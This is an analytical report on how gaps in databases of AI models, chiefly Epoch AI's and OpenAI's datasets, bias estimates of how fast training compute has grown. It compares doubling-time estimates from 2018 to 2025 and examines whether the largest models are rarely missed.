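The third step is right if "uniformly" means in proportion to the number of models in each period, but not if it means in equal numbers. The data contained 20 models from 2010 to 2016 and 79 from 2016 to 2022. Suppose we add 20 small models to each period, each 1 OOM below that period's existing average. The average would fall by 0.50 OOM in the first period but only 0.20 in the second. Spread over the six years between the periods' midpoints, that difference would raise estimated growth by about 0.05 OOM a year. For estimated growth to stay the same, the small models must also be equally far below the others in both periods. If the gap widens over time, even proportionate additions reduce estimated growth.

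**The period before 2010.** The formula supports the prediction that growth would look slightly slower. More low-compute models toward the end of the period lower the end of the line, but the effect is small because the data cover 58 years. Even if the excess fell by 0.8 OOM over that time, as in the worked example, the slope would fall by only 0.014 OOM a year, and the doubling time would lengthen from 21.3 to about 23 months. The small number of models is a bigger problem for this period than the missing small ones, because with only 19 models the 95% interval for the doubling time already runs from 17 to 29 months.

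The fifth step, which concerns the recent period, depends on differences in growth between groups of models rather than on when the missing models appeared. The study's own fits support it only in part. From 2016 to 2022, training compute doubled every 6.7 months across all models. It doubled every 5.9 months across the 60 that remain without the large-scale group, which the study defines as systems with compute far above others of their date. Giving smaller models more weight therefore does shorten the doubling time in that period. But from 2010 to 2022, the doubling time was 5.6 months with or without the large-scale group. Because that group appeared only in late 2015, its slow growth flattens the later part of the trend line, but its arrival also raises that part relative to the earlier one. Over the whole period, the two effects roughly cancel.

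The prediction also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that training compute grew as fast for the missing small models as for the recorded ones outside the large-scale group. The compute used in experiments that always run on a single chip can grow only as fast as better chips and longer runs allow. Adding many such experiments to the data would lengthen the estimated doubling time.

The fifth step is also in tension with the fourth. If recent little-cited papers are easier to find, that could also be true within the recent period, with more small models found from 2021 than from 2011. That would lengthen the doubling time, while the effect in the fifth step would shorten it. Sevilla and colleagues gave a reason to expect better archives only over decades, so the lengthening effect may be weak after 2010, but they did not compare the two effects.

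**Large and recent models.** Under "Selection bias", Sevilla and colleagues conclude that additional large models in later years would make the doubling time longer. This claim is the hardest to reconcile with the rest. By the reasoning of the fourth step, additional small models in later years make growth look slower, so additional large ones should make it look faster and shorten the doubling time. The conclusion can be right if the additional large models are spread evenly over the recent period and their training compute grows more slowly than that of the others, as the fifth step supposes, but it is wrong if they are concentrated toward the end.

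In the study's fits, the line for large-scale models was about 3.1 OOM above the line for the rest in 2016 and about 1.5 OOM above it in 2022. If large-scale models make up a quarter of the data throughout, they raise the overall average by 0.78 OOM at the start and 0.37 OOM at the end, which lowers the slope by about 0.07 OOM a year. If their share instead rises from 10% to 40%, they raise the average by 0.31 OOM at the start and 0.59 OOM at the end, which raises the slope by about 0.05 OOM a year. "Large and recent" describes the second pattern better than the first, so the bias that Sevilla and colleagues identified is at least as likely to make doubling times too short as too long.

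### How adding models can make the estimate worse

Adding models to a database can make its growth estimate less accurate, even when the data change as the database's staff predicted. Suppose a database records the upper half of the models at every date. Its level is 0.8 orders of magnitude (OOM) too high, but its growth rate of 0.60 OOM a year is correct. The staff then look for the missing small models and find all of those from the latest year, fewer from each earlier year, and none from the first. Adding them lowers the later levels more than the early ones, so the estimated growth rate falls below the true rate.

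The database now has more models, and its average is closer to the truth in every year but the first. But its estimated growth rate is less accurate, at about 0.52 OOM a year. The estimate returns to 0.60 only if the staff also recover the early small models. So as coverage improves, the error in the slope can rise before it falls.

*The Data Addition Dilemma (2024)* makes the general point that more data can mislead when the chance of inclusion depends on the quantity being studied, and that a larger sample cannot correct for this. For a trend, the added data can even create the bias. The original database and the complete one both give the right growth rate, but the partly filled one doesn't.

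Adding recent small models would help a database with the opposite gap. If the database had all the small models from year 0 but was missing them by year 10, the fitted growth rate would be 0.68 OOM a year, and adding recent small models would bring it down toward 0.60. Whether adding easily found recent models improves the estimate therefore depends on how well the database covers small models from earlier years, for which evidence is hardest to find.

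Epoch AI's notability criteria give some protection, because an obscure small model joins the full database but not the notable subset. For instance, Epoch AI classes *Scaling scaling laws with board games*, a paper that trained small models to study how performance changes with scale, as not notable. But the criterion that admits models costing a million dollars to train adds high-compute models mainly to the later part of the trend, because few models before the mid-2010s are likely to have cost that much. The resulting growth rate would be too high as an estimate for all published models, but the criterion causes no such error in an estimate for notable models, because it is part of what defines them.

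## How growth estimates changed as the databases grew

Between 2018 and 2024, the number of models behind the standard estimate of recent compute growth rose from 15 to 333. Comparing the estimates as the dataset grew roughly tests how much they depend on coverage. The published doubling times seem to stabilize, at 3.4 months in 2018, 5.6 months in 2022 and 5.9 months in 2024, but this is partly a coincidence, because the later data give very different growth rates for parts of the same period.

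### Three early estimates

For OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez fitted a line to 15 systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing programs AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. They found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months, which is more than tenfold growth a year. (An earlier version of the post, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*, gave 3.5 months.)

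Amodei and Hernandez chose fairly famous results whose training compute was high by the standards of the day and could be worked out from the published details. They left recent results that needed only modest compute out of the fit, though they described some in an appendix. The 3.4-month doubling time therefore mainly describes projects that used a lot of compute. They did not apply the rule strictly, since they included DQN, a 2013 program that learned to play Atari games with about 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP, some 200 times less than AlexNet. A low point early in the period makes the fitted line steeper, and so does a high point near the end, such as AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's estimate, AlphaGo Zero used over 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet.

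In 2019, Girish Sastry and colleagues extended the analysis back to 1959 with ten older papers. They looked for "headline results", such as the perceptron, an early neural network, and LeNet-5, which recognized handwritten digits. The compute used for these results doubled about every two years until 2012. Many old papers omit hardware details, so OpenAI aimed only to estimate their compute to the right order of magnitude, rather than within the factor of 2 to 3 it aimed for with later systems.

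Alex Lyzhov then added seven newer models to the 2018 data in *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), and concluded that the fast trend had ended almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov chose large and ambitious experiments after checking that no others had used more compute. The compute used in the largest training runs had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. Sevilla and colleagues summarize this as a doubling time of more than two years. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero.

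A comparison between record holders depends heavily on the figures for one or two models. Epoch AI's latest fit is based on a list that puts AlphaGo Zero at only 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 200 times less than OpenAI's estimate implies. By that figure, GPT-3 used almost 500 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero. The largest model of 2016 and 2017 would then be GNMT, a Google translation system, and the record would have doubled about every eight months between GNMT and GPT-3. That is still slower than the 2018 trend, but much faster than Lyzhov estimated.

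Epoch AI's list gives no reason for the revision. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI noted that most of AlphaGo Zero's compute went into simulating games to generate training data, so the newer figure may exclude the simulations.

### The 2022 dataset

Sevilla and colleagues' dataset had 123 models, about eight times as many as OpenAI's original one. To be included, a model had to advance the state of the art and have at least one of the following: over 1,000 citations, historical importance, an important performance gain or a notable use. It did not need high compute. For the 98 models from 2010 onward, training compute doubled every 5.6 months, with a 95% interval of 5.0 to 6.2. The doubling time was almost the same, 5.7 months, when the analysis started in 2012, as OpenAI's had.

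In a summary of the study, Sevilla and colleagues suggested that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure had overestimated the growth rate by about a factor of two. Over five years, compute grows about 200,000-fold if it doubles every 3.4 months and about 1,500-fold if it doubles every 5.7 months.

Sevilla and colleagues found that the larger sample did not explain the slower growth. They refitted OpenAI's period, from September 2012 to December 2017, with their own 31 models, twice as many as OpenAI had used. The doubling time was 3.7 months (95% interval 2.8 to 6.2), close to OpenAI's estimate.

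They suggested that the disagreement arose either because growth had slowed after 2017, or because a separate group of large-scale models had appeared in late 2015 and OpenAI had fitted one line to two trends. The relevant fits are below.

| Models | September 2012 to December 2017 | December 2017 to February 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.7 months (31 models) | 4.5 months (62 models) |
| Large-scale | 3.0 months (7 models, from September 2015) | 8.7 months (15 models) |
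| Others | 4.5 months (24 models) | 4.2 months (47 models) |

Sevilla and colleagues preferred the second explanation, in which models outside the large-scale group kept growing at about the same rate. They preferred it because it seemed to predict developments after 2017 better than a single trend did, and because a drastic change in funding could account for the large-scale models. It also explains why Lyzhov, who looked only at very large models, found such slow growth. But seven models over little more than two years are weak evidence for a separate trend, and Sevilla and colleagues said they were not confident in the distinction.

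In the fits to all models, the doubling time is 3.7 months before December 2017 and 4.5 months after, yet a single line through the whole period gives 5.7 months, longer than either. This is possible because the earlier line ends at about 10^21 FLOP and the later one starts at about 5 × 10^19. The compute of typical models surely did not fall twentyfold in a month, so either the kind of model in the dataset changed around then, or the scatter made one or both of the shorter lines too steep.

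### What 19 early models can establish

For the 58 years before 2010, Sevilla and colleagues had only 19 models. They estimated a doubling time of 21.3 months, with a 95% interval of 17.0 to 29.3. Another table in the paper gives an interval of 16.2 to 31.3 for the same models, presumably because the bootstrap draws different random samples each time. The abstract rounds the estimate to 20 months, while the conclusion gives 18.

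Nineteen models are enough to show that compute grew much more slowly before 2010 than afterwards. The long period makes up for the small number of models, because the same scatter changes the slope of a trend line less over a long period than over a short one. The fastest growth in the interval for the earlier period, a doubling every 17 months, is far slower than the slowest in the interval for the later period, a doubling every 6.2 months.

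The interval may make the early growth rate look more certain than it is. From 1952 to 2010, compute grew by a factor of about 10^7 at one end and about 10^12 at the other. Sevilla and colleagues say the trend roughly matches Moore's law, which they describe as a doubling of transistor density about every two years. The interval includes a doubling time of two years, but also one of 18 months, so the data can't show that AI compute grew at the same rate as hardware improved.

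The data cannot show whether growth was steady. A line fitted to half the period, with half the models, would have a margin of error almost three times as large as a line fitted to the whole period. The margin would be at least 0.13 OOM a year in either direction, on a growth rate of only 0.17, so an acceleration in the 1980s or a pause in the 1990s could easily go unnoticed.

All of this is sampling noise. Adding more models would reduce it, but would not remove bias if those models were also famous systems that used unusually large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues' similar estimate of two years does little to rule out this bias, since they also relied on famous results.

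The long period also limits the effect of bias. The gap between recorded and typical models would have to change by 2.7 OOM over the 58 years to shift the growth rate by the sampling margin, about 0.05 OOM a year. The gap would have to change by about 27 OOM, more than the entire range of compute in the data, to make growth before 2010 as fast as growth afterwards. Missing models therefore cannot explain the acceleration around 2010, although they could account for a few months of the early doubling time.

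Adding the seven models from 2010 and 2011 shortens the estimate to 19.6 months, well within the interval. Epoch AI has since recorded many more early models, but its 2024 study and its latest fit to notable models both start in 2010, so neither updates the early estimate.

### The 2024 update

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models released since 2010, compared with 98 in 2022. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI estimated that training compute had grown 4.1x a year (90% interval 3.7x to 4.6x). It gave the 2022 result as 4.4x (95% interval 3.8x to 5.3x) and concluded that the trend had held.

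| Dataset | Period | Models | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and Hernandez (2018) | 2012 to 2018 | 15 | 3.4 months |
| Sastry and colleagues (2019) | 1959 to 2012 | 10 | About 2 years |
| Lyzhov (2021) | 2018 to 2020 | 7 newer models | Over 2 years |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months |
| Sevilla and colleagues (2022) | 2010 to 2022 | 98 | 5.6 months |
| Epoch AI (2024) | 2010 to May 2024 | 333 | 5.9 months |

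Sevilla and colleagues had predicted that a larger sample would shorten recent doubling times, because it would give more weight to smaller models, whose compute seemed to be growing faster. The doubling time instead lengthened slightly, but the change is small enough that sampling noise alone could produce it, so it doesn't refute the prediction. Converted to a 90% interval, the 2022 estimate would range from about 3.9x to 5.2x, which overlaps most of the 2024 interval.

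The two estimates also differ in ways other than coverage. The later fit covers more than two additional years, during which growth may have been faster or slower. Sevilla and colleagues subjectively chose which models from 2020 onward to include and removed low-compute outliers, so Epoch AI might have selected different kinds of model in 2024 even if it had used the same written criteria. Revisions like the one to AlphaGo Zero can also change a trend when coverage stays the same.

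Epoch AI estimated that training compute has grown 4.4x a year since the 2022 study, but the 90% interval, from 1.5x to 11.8x, is too wide to help separate these causes.

In the 2024 study, Epoch AI also fitted a line to notable models released between 2010 and June 2020, to see what forecasters could have predicted before GPT-3. It found growth of 3.2x a year (90% interval 2.7x to 3.8x), well below the 4.4x that the smaller dataset had given for a period only about 20 months longer. This suggests that the 4.4x and 4.1x estimates are close because the additional models lowered estimated growth in the 2010s and the newest models raised the overall rate again.

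Epoch AI tested for an acceleration by letting the growth rate change once. The best fit put the change in December 2018, with growth of about 5.6x a year afterwards. But only 42% of its bootstrap samples favored a change over a constant growth rate, and the 90% interval for the later rate ran from 3.9x to more than 100,000x a year. Epoch AI concluded that it could not rule out an acceleration.

### The same periods with later data

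A cleaner test would keep the period fixed and change only the data. Nobody seems to have published such a test for the periods in the 2022 study, but the results can be calculated because Epoch AI lists the date and compute of every model in its latest fit. The right-hand columns below give least-squares fits to that list, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard error of the slope. The middle row starts in October 2015 because the fit that Sevilla and colleagues label "2016-2022" appears to include AlphaGo Fan, which dates from that month.

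| Period | Models in 2022 | Doubling time, months | Models in later list | Doubling time, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 (2.8 to 6.2) | 73 | 10 (6 to 43) |
| October 2015 to February 2022 | 79 | 6.7 (4.9 to 10.0) | 204 | 5.2 (4.3 to 6.5) |
| 2010 to February 2022 | 98 | 5.6 (5.0 to 6.2) | 251 | 6.4 (5.7 to 7.3) |

With 73 models, estimated growth over OpenAI's original period falls from about 1.0 OOM a year to 0.35, and the doubling time almost triples. The estimate had looked safe in 2022, when doubling the number of models barely changed it. The revised AlphaGo figures explain only a small part of the fall. If AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master both had the compute that OpenAI's estimate implies for AlphaGo Zero, growth would still be only 0.41 OOM a year.

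Most of the rest seems to come from small language models. Of the 59 models in the list from 2016 to 2018, 19 are language models trained with less than 10^18 FLOP, compared with 6 of the 132 models from 2019 to 2021. Many of the small ones have "WT2" in their names, for WikiText-2, a small collection of text on which researchers compared language models. A model could be notable for a record score on such a test even if it took little compute to train. Average log compute in the list is therefore almost flat from 2015 to 2018, at between 18.3 and 18.6, and then jumps to 20.1 in 2019.

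These models make growth look slower in OpenAI's period, because they come at its end, and faster from October 2015 to February 2022, because they come near the start. With the later list, the trend line for October 2015 to February 2022 starts about 40 times lower than in the 2022 study and ends about 7 times lower.

A few models can have a large effect on the growth estimate for a period this short. Nine of the 73 models in OpenAI's period date from 2016 or 2017 and used less than 10^17 FLOP, about a fifth of AlexNet's compute. Leaving out those nine raises estimated growth from 0.35 to 0.60 OOM a year. But leaving out all 22 models below 10^17 FLOP, including the 13 from earlier years, gives 0.36, almost the same as with every model included. The effect depends on whether low-compute models are missing more from one end of the period than the other, as the formula for the bias implies.

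The longest period is the fairest test of the 2022 prediction, because the 2022 estimate was most precise for that period. As predicted, the larger sample lowered the line. But the line fell about 16-fold at its end and only about twofold at its start, so the doubling time lengthened from 5.6 to 6.4 months, although the prediction was that it would shorten. Sevilla and colleagues had expected recent small models to be easier to find than those from many decades ago. A similar imbalance seems to exist within the period since 2010, and it outweighs the effect they predicted for recent years.

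The doubling time from October 2015 onward is shorter, as predicted, but much of the change comes from small models being concentrated near the start of the period, not from faster growth among them.

These comparisons still don't fully isolate the effect of coverage. Epoch AI has also revised some compute figures and now counts costly models as notable, although the cost criterion should make growth look faster, not slower. Sevilla and colleagues removed unusually small models, but that would not explain the difference over the longest period. Growth stays at about 0.57 OOM a year without the six models furthest below the trend line, compared with about 0.64 in the 2022 study. That difference could be chance, since the two intervals overlap. The change in OpenAI's period is harder to attribute to chance, because those intervals barely touch.

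It is harder to say which estimate is closer to the truth. If the additional small models met the notability criteria and should have been in the 2022 dataset, the slower growth for 2012 to 2017 is the better estimate for notable models. But Epoch AI's staff may have searched the language-model papers of 2016 to 2018 unusually thoroughly, for instance during their research on algorithmic progress. If they missed similar models from 2012 to 2015, the later list understates growth in OpenAI's period, so the 10-month estimate is too slow, though the 3.7-month estimate could still be too fast.

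The latest fit, which runs to September 2025, puts growth since 2010 at 4.7x a year, up from 4.1x in the 2024 study. The number of models rose from 333 to 428, but only 56 of them date from June 2024 or later, so Epoch AI must also have added about 40 from the years covered by the earlier study. Of the 56 newest models, only four used less than 10^23 FLOP, and none used less than 7 × 10^21. The estimate could have risen because growth sped up at the end of the period or because the database has too few recent small models. Epoch AI's most recent update of *Trends in AI*, from November 2026, doesn't settle the question because it gives a growth rate only for frontier language models.

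## The argument that models trained with the most compute are rarely missed

A common defence of Epoch AI's database is that it includes nearly all of the largest models, even though it misses many small ones. Training a very large model costs millions of dollars, and developers that spend that much usually announce the result. If this is right, the missing models are mostly small, so the average compute of the recorded models is too high at every date. The trend line would then also be too high, but its slope could be too steep, too shallow or about right.

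### The premises and who states them

The argument runs as follows:

1. Developers usually announce models that cost a lot to train.
2. Models trained with a lot of compute tend to set benchmark records, attract citations or gain many users.
3. Epoch AI selects models on those signs, on training cost, and on size within a family of models.
4. Most of the models it misses therefore used little compute.

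Nobody seems to have published all four steps together, but Epoch AI's researchers have stated most of them separately. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives the fullest statement. It says it is likely that the largest models of any given time "will be publicly known, whereas smaller AI models may not be". Models near the top are also "well-covered by the dataset", partly because they qualify as notable sooner. A very large model usually meets the cost criterion on release and often sets a record too, while a small one may not qualify until it has enough citations or users.

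In their 2024 search for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, Rahman and colleagues looked through benchmark leaderboards because the models trained with the most compute tend to perform best.

These judgements come from people who know the database well, but none includes an estimate of how many very large models are missing.

### Distance from the largest model

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, make the argument more precise because they use notable models to forecast how many models will exceed legal compute thresholds. In their view, coverage depends on how close a model's training compute is to that of the largest model of its date. In 2023 the largest was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Most models trained with about 10^25 FLOP probably met at least one criterion for notability, so a count of notable models at that scale should be nearly complete.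 Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP were far less likely to meet one, so a count at that scale would be much too low.

The cost criterion explains much of this difference. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 10^23 FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars at December 2023 cloud prices. If cost is proportional to compute, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP cost tens of millions, far more than the $1 million needed to qualify, while one trained with 10^22 FLOP cost only tens of thousands. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. This is consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that the model used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

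If cost is proportional to compute, every model within 2 OOM of the largest qualifies under the 1% rule that Epoch AI now applies. Kumar and Manning's claim is therefore close to true by definition for models near the top. But a model can qualify without anyone at Epoch AI knowing about it, and Kumar and Manning's example doesn't address that. The cost criterion also requires a cost estimate, which is hard to make when the compute is unknown. The 2022 dataset had no cost criterion, so it lacked this safeguard.

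Published counts of models above 10^23 FLOP are consistent with coverage being lower for models whose training compute is further below that of the largest model. The table compares how many of these models Epoch AI knew of with how many were notable and had a compute figure.

| Models above 10^23 FLOP | All known | Notable, with a compute figure | Compute of the largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
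| Released in 2022 | 21 | 20 | 10 to 100 times the threshold |
| Released in 2023 | 42 | 25 | 500 times |
| All years to May 2025 | At least 324 | 84 | About 4,600 times |

The totals for 2022 and 2023 come from Rahman and colleagues, and the notable models for those years come from Kumar and Manning, who used a copy of the database from about a year later. Some of the notable models may therefore be missing from the earlier totals, and the true shares could be somewhat lower than the table shows. The bottom row comes from Epoch AI's 2025 forecast and includes models that only probably exceed the threshold. Even so, the share fell sharply in one year, from 20 out of 21 to 25 out of 42, as models trained with 10^23 FLOP went from fairly big to unremarkable.

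However, Epoch AI knew about all 324 models in the bottom row. It left 168 of them out of the notable set because they met none of the notability criteria, and another 72 were notable but had no compute figure. The table measures how selective the criteria are. A large model that nobody at Epoch AI had heard of would not appear in either column.

### What the 2024 search found

A search that starts outside the database comes closer to a real test. Rahman and colleagues used leaderboards, model repositories, lists kept by Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models, and blog posts and press releases from major laboratories, though they did not check all of these exhaustively. They also searched the web in 15 languages other than English. In each language they entered three to six AI keywords into the most popular search engine (Baidu for Chinese, Yandex for Russian, Naver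 for Korean and Google for the rest) and looked at the first 100 results for each.

The search could find only announced models, so it could not test whether developers announce the models they train with the most compute. It did show where to look for large models. Of the 81 models that Rahman and colleagues confirmed, companies alone developed 71 and universities alone developed two. Only 17 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, 36 had a preprint or something similar, and 28 had no academic documentation.

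Rahman and colleagues also searched the scholarly literature and the bibliographies of papers, but found no large model there that their other methods had missed. This partly answers the objection that citations measure influence and not compute. The objection is correct, and Rahman and colleagues noted that large models are not always highly cited. But it hardly matters for recent large models, because leaderboards, repositories and news reports lead to them even when they are rarely cited.

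The Chinese results are much less reassuring. The Baidu searches found many large models that were new to Epoch AI, even though their developers had announced them and Chinese media had covered them extensively. Some may also have ranked high on Chinese leaderboards, which Rahman and colleagues checked for missing models. So the first two premises could hold for all of these models, yet the database lacked them because its staff had not been looking in the right places. The argument therefore also needs the premise that the people compiling the database see the announcements.

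This failure is more serious if the models were large. Rahman and colleagues don't list the ones they found through Baidu, but their totals limit how many there could be and how large they were. Chinese organizations developed 19 of the 81 confirmed models, so the Baidu searches probably added no more than about a quarter of the confirmed list. Twelve of the Chinese models had downloadable weights. Only about five downloadable models from any country exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and one of those was Falcon-180B, from the United Arab Emirates. At least eight of the 12 therefore used less than 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute.

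Most of the newly found models were therefore probably trained with much less compute than the largest models. That is consistent with Kumar and Manning's version of the argument, in which coverage is better for models trained with more compute, but it contradicts the broader claim that a model costing hundreds of thousands of dollars or more is unlikely to be missed.

The automated searches that followed should prevent a repeat of the Chinese gap for models that appear in the news. They help less in fields where performance is hard to compare. Of the 81 confirmed models, 69 were language models, while the 86 unconfirmed models included a higher proportion of image, video and robotics systems. Leaderboards work well for language models because developers run the same tests. When Epoch AI later looked for very large image and video models, it found no standard benchmarks, so it had to rely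 on user preferences and what it knew about each developer's hardware.

Small models can also score highly on benchmarks. In mid-2025 the image generator Recraft V3 was near the top of the leaderboards, although its developer probably lacked the resources for a training run of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI recognises many benchmarks, including any with ten submissions from at least three research groups, and its staff can mark a model as notable for being unusually cost-efficient. Many low-compute models get into the notable set this way, as the small language models of 2016 to 2018 did. This is consistent with the argument, which is only that the large models are present, but it means that the mix of small models in the data depends on which benchmarks were popular at the time.

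### Large models that turned up later

If databases rarely miss the largest models, few such models should be added years after their release. This is difficult to check because Epoch AI's changelog records only changes to the documentation, although entries are added almost daily, including older models that staff have newly identified as notable. Someone could compare dated copies of the database and list the large models that were added late, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

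The best available evidence is a later search by Epoch AI for models above 10^25 FLOP, whose results run to mid-2025. Epoch's staff reviewed all recent releases from seven companies known to have enough hardware: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. They then searched leaderboards for any model that scored at least as well as the weakest model known to exceed 10^25 FLOP, and checked Chinese leaderboards and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face. They found 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that were probably below it but that they could not rule out.

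For 2023, the year in Kumar and Manning's example, the dedicated search supports the argument. Their copy of the notable set had four models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of that year, and the later list also has four from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The search found no missing model of that size from that year. However, the two lists are not independent, because Epoch AI compiled both and adds whatever it finds to the same database.

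The list also contains a possible counterexample to the argument, Aramco Metabrain AI, a language model that Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, announced in March 2024. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, based on its parameter count and the amount of training data. Rahman and colleagues counted models up to 31 March 2024, but the countries they name for their 81 confirmed models do not include Saudi Arabia. Either they missed the model or they knew of it and had not confirmed its compute. By the figures in the later list, it was among the ten models with the most training compute when Aramco announced it.

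A gap of a few weeks could be a delay, since Epoch AI expects less prominent releases to take it months. But the argument implies that a model of this size would be prominent. Aramco is not a well-known AI developer, and its model got less attention than its compute would suggest. Of the 33 models on the list, 13 came from outside the seven companies that Epoch AI reviewed most thoroughly. These include Aramco's model, five from Anthropic, and two each from Mistral, Inflection and the Chinese company Zhipu. Epoch AI found all 13, but a search confined to companies known to own enough chips would have missed more than a third of the list.

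### Secret, failed and undocumented models

Searches of public sources can't count models that developers never announce. Rahman and colleagues suggested identifying every organization capable of training a large model, but that was beyond the scope of their work. The later search did part of this by starting from companies with enough hardware, but a list of capable companies doesn't show how many large models they trained.

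The first of two replies is that companies train large models to sell access to them, attract investors or gain prestige, all of which require publicity. Meta announced Llama 4 Behemoth while it was still training the model, and Epoch AI put it on the list with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The need for publicity makes permanent secrecy less likely, but a company might have good reasons to use a model only internally, and nobody can tell from its rivals' announcements how often that happens.

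The other reply is that secret models are irrelevant because Epoch AI requires documentation, so the notable set describes only public models. This is true by definition, and leaving out secret models doesn't affect the growth rate for public ones. But the set then can't support claims about how much compute developers actually use. Anyone who wants to know how fast the largest training runs are growing still has to consider secret models.

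Temporary secrecy causes a smaller problem. Epoch AI notes in its 2025 forecast that developers release models some time after they finish training them, so models appear on the trend later than they were trained. If every developer waited six months, a trend growing by 0.6 OOM a year would be 0.3 OOM too low at each date, but its slope would be correct. Growth would look slower than it was only if the wait became longer over time. If the wait lengthened from three months to nine over a decade, the estimated growth rate would be about 0.03 OOM a year too low.

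Failed training runs are harder to dismiss, because two of the argument's premises fail for them. If a company spends $20 million on a model that performs badly, it has less reason to announce the model, and even if announced, the model sets no records and gains few users. It would still meet the cost criterion for notability, but Epoch AI would not find it through leaderboards. The evidence that large models perform well comes from large models that people have found, which are more likely to be the successful ones. The number of costly failures is unknown.

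Some models are hidden inside widely used products. In their 2024 report, Rahman and colleagues gave the example of Tako, ByteDance's chatbot in TikTok. They were almost certain that it did not run on GPT-4, but could not tell how much compute or data had gone into it. The image generator Craiyon might also have contained a large model, possibly one based on the existing Stable Diffusion. Epoch AI found both products because they were widely used, as the argument predicts, but could not tell what models they contained.

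### The period before 2010

The argument is much weaker for early models. It depends on leaderboards, repositories, press coverage and a criterion based on cost, but before 2010 leaderboards and repositories barely existed and few models would have cost enough to qualify. Epoch AI takes its early entries from textbooks and reviews, which cover work because it influenced later research.

Epoch AI's criteria admit a historically significant model even if it never advanced the state of the art, on the grounds that many breakthroughs in neural networks performed worse than rival methods when they were new. The record could therefore include experiments that used little compute but had a good idea, and omit systems that used far more and led nowhere. If a telephone company in the 1990s had spent months of computer time training a speech recogniser and then abandoned it, textbook authors would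 have had little reason to mention it.

Another likely gap is large models that used methods other than deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses many-layered neural networks. Epoch AI warns that its early coverage is especially sparse for these methods, some of which also needed a lot of computation. Sevilla and colleagues note that researchers were training support-vector machines, a different kind of model, on graphics processors by 2008. Someone writing a history after neural networks had become dominant could easily overlook a large system of this kind.

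The early data can't show whether the largest models are included. Of the 19 models from before 2010 in the 2022 study, ten used more compute than any earlier model in the dataset. But many models would set such a record even if larger ones were missing, because the dataset has only one model every three years on average and compute was trending upward. The ten were the largest to date only among models that somebody later wrote about.

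For the early period, the missing models could be large, small or both, so it is uncertain even whether the estimated level is too high or too low. After about 2020, the missing models are more clearly the small ones. The years between are mixed, because companies had begun to train very large models by 2016 but the foreign-language searches did not reach back that far.

### From finding large models to estimating growth

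Even if Epoch AI finds every very large model that a developer announces, it might not know how much compute each one took. Of the 33 models on its list above 10^25 FLOP, eight had no compute figure, because Epoch AI could say only that they probably exceeded the threshold. These included OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of them well known.

Complete data on the largest models would not make the average growth rate correct either. An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose that log compute at each date is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 OOM, about the spread in Epoch AI's notable models, and that its mean rises by 0.60 OOM a year. The database always records the 10% of models trained with the most compute, with accurate figures. It records 20% of the others in year 0 and 80% in year 10.

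The top tenth of models averages 3.9 OOM above the rest. In year 0 it makes up 36% of recorded models instead of 10%, so the recorded average is 1.0 OOM too high. By year 10 it makes up 12%, and the average is only about 0.1 OOM too high. If the excess falls steadily, the fitted growth rate is 0.51 OOM a year, or 3.2x, when the true rate is 4.0x. Reversing the order of the two coverage rates gives 0.69 OOM a year, or 4.9x, and no large models are missing from the database in either case.

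Kumar and Manning's version of the argument could support a correct slope, but only with further assumptions. If coverage depended only on a model's distance from the largest, and the spread of models below the largest kept the same shape, the recorded average would be too high by the same amount every year. There is some support for a stable shape in Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, where Epoch found no clear trend between 2010 and 2024 in how compute was distributed among notable models relative to the largest. However, the distribution varied so much that using 2017's instead of 2010's could change the forecast number of large models by up to a factor of two.

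That evidence comes from the recorded models, so it can't show whether the missing ones kept the same distribution. Even among the recorded models, the share with more than a tenth of the largest model's compute has fallen. The number of notable models above that threshold grew by about 11% a year, while the total number of notable models grew by nearly 20%. The assumption that coverage depends only on distance is also wrong for at least part of the period, because Epoch AI has changed its criteria, added languages and searched some years more thoroughly than others.

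The argument is more useful for estimates that exclude small models. A trend fitted only to the largest models at each date does not depend on how many small ones the database includes, but it depends heavily on finding models like Aramco's and having an accurate compute figure for each.

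## Growth among the largest models only

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of the ten largest models at any time grew 5.3x a year from 2010 to May 2024, and about 4.2x a year after 2018.

Missing small models don't affect estimates of growth among the largest models, but random gaps can. If a database misses models at random, the average training compute of the recorded models is still about right, but the largest recorded model is often smaller than the largest that exists. If coverage improves over time, this shortfall shrinks, which makes growth among the largest models look faster than it is.

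### Three ways to pick the largest models

The simplest method is to keep only record-setters, the models that used more training compute than every earlier one. Sevilla and colleagues counted 26 between 1952 and 2022, leaving out two versions of the Go program AlphaGo. They advised against fitting trends to record-setters, because a few unusually expensive projects are likely to dominate the result. *Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023) used a looser rule that admits any model with at least 10% of the previous record holder's compute. Poleg plots the record itself month by month in *Frontier training compute*.

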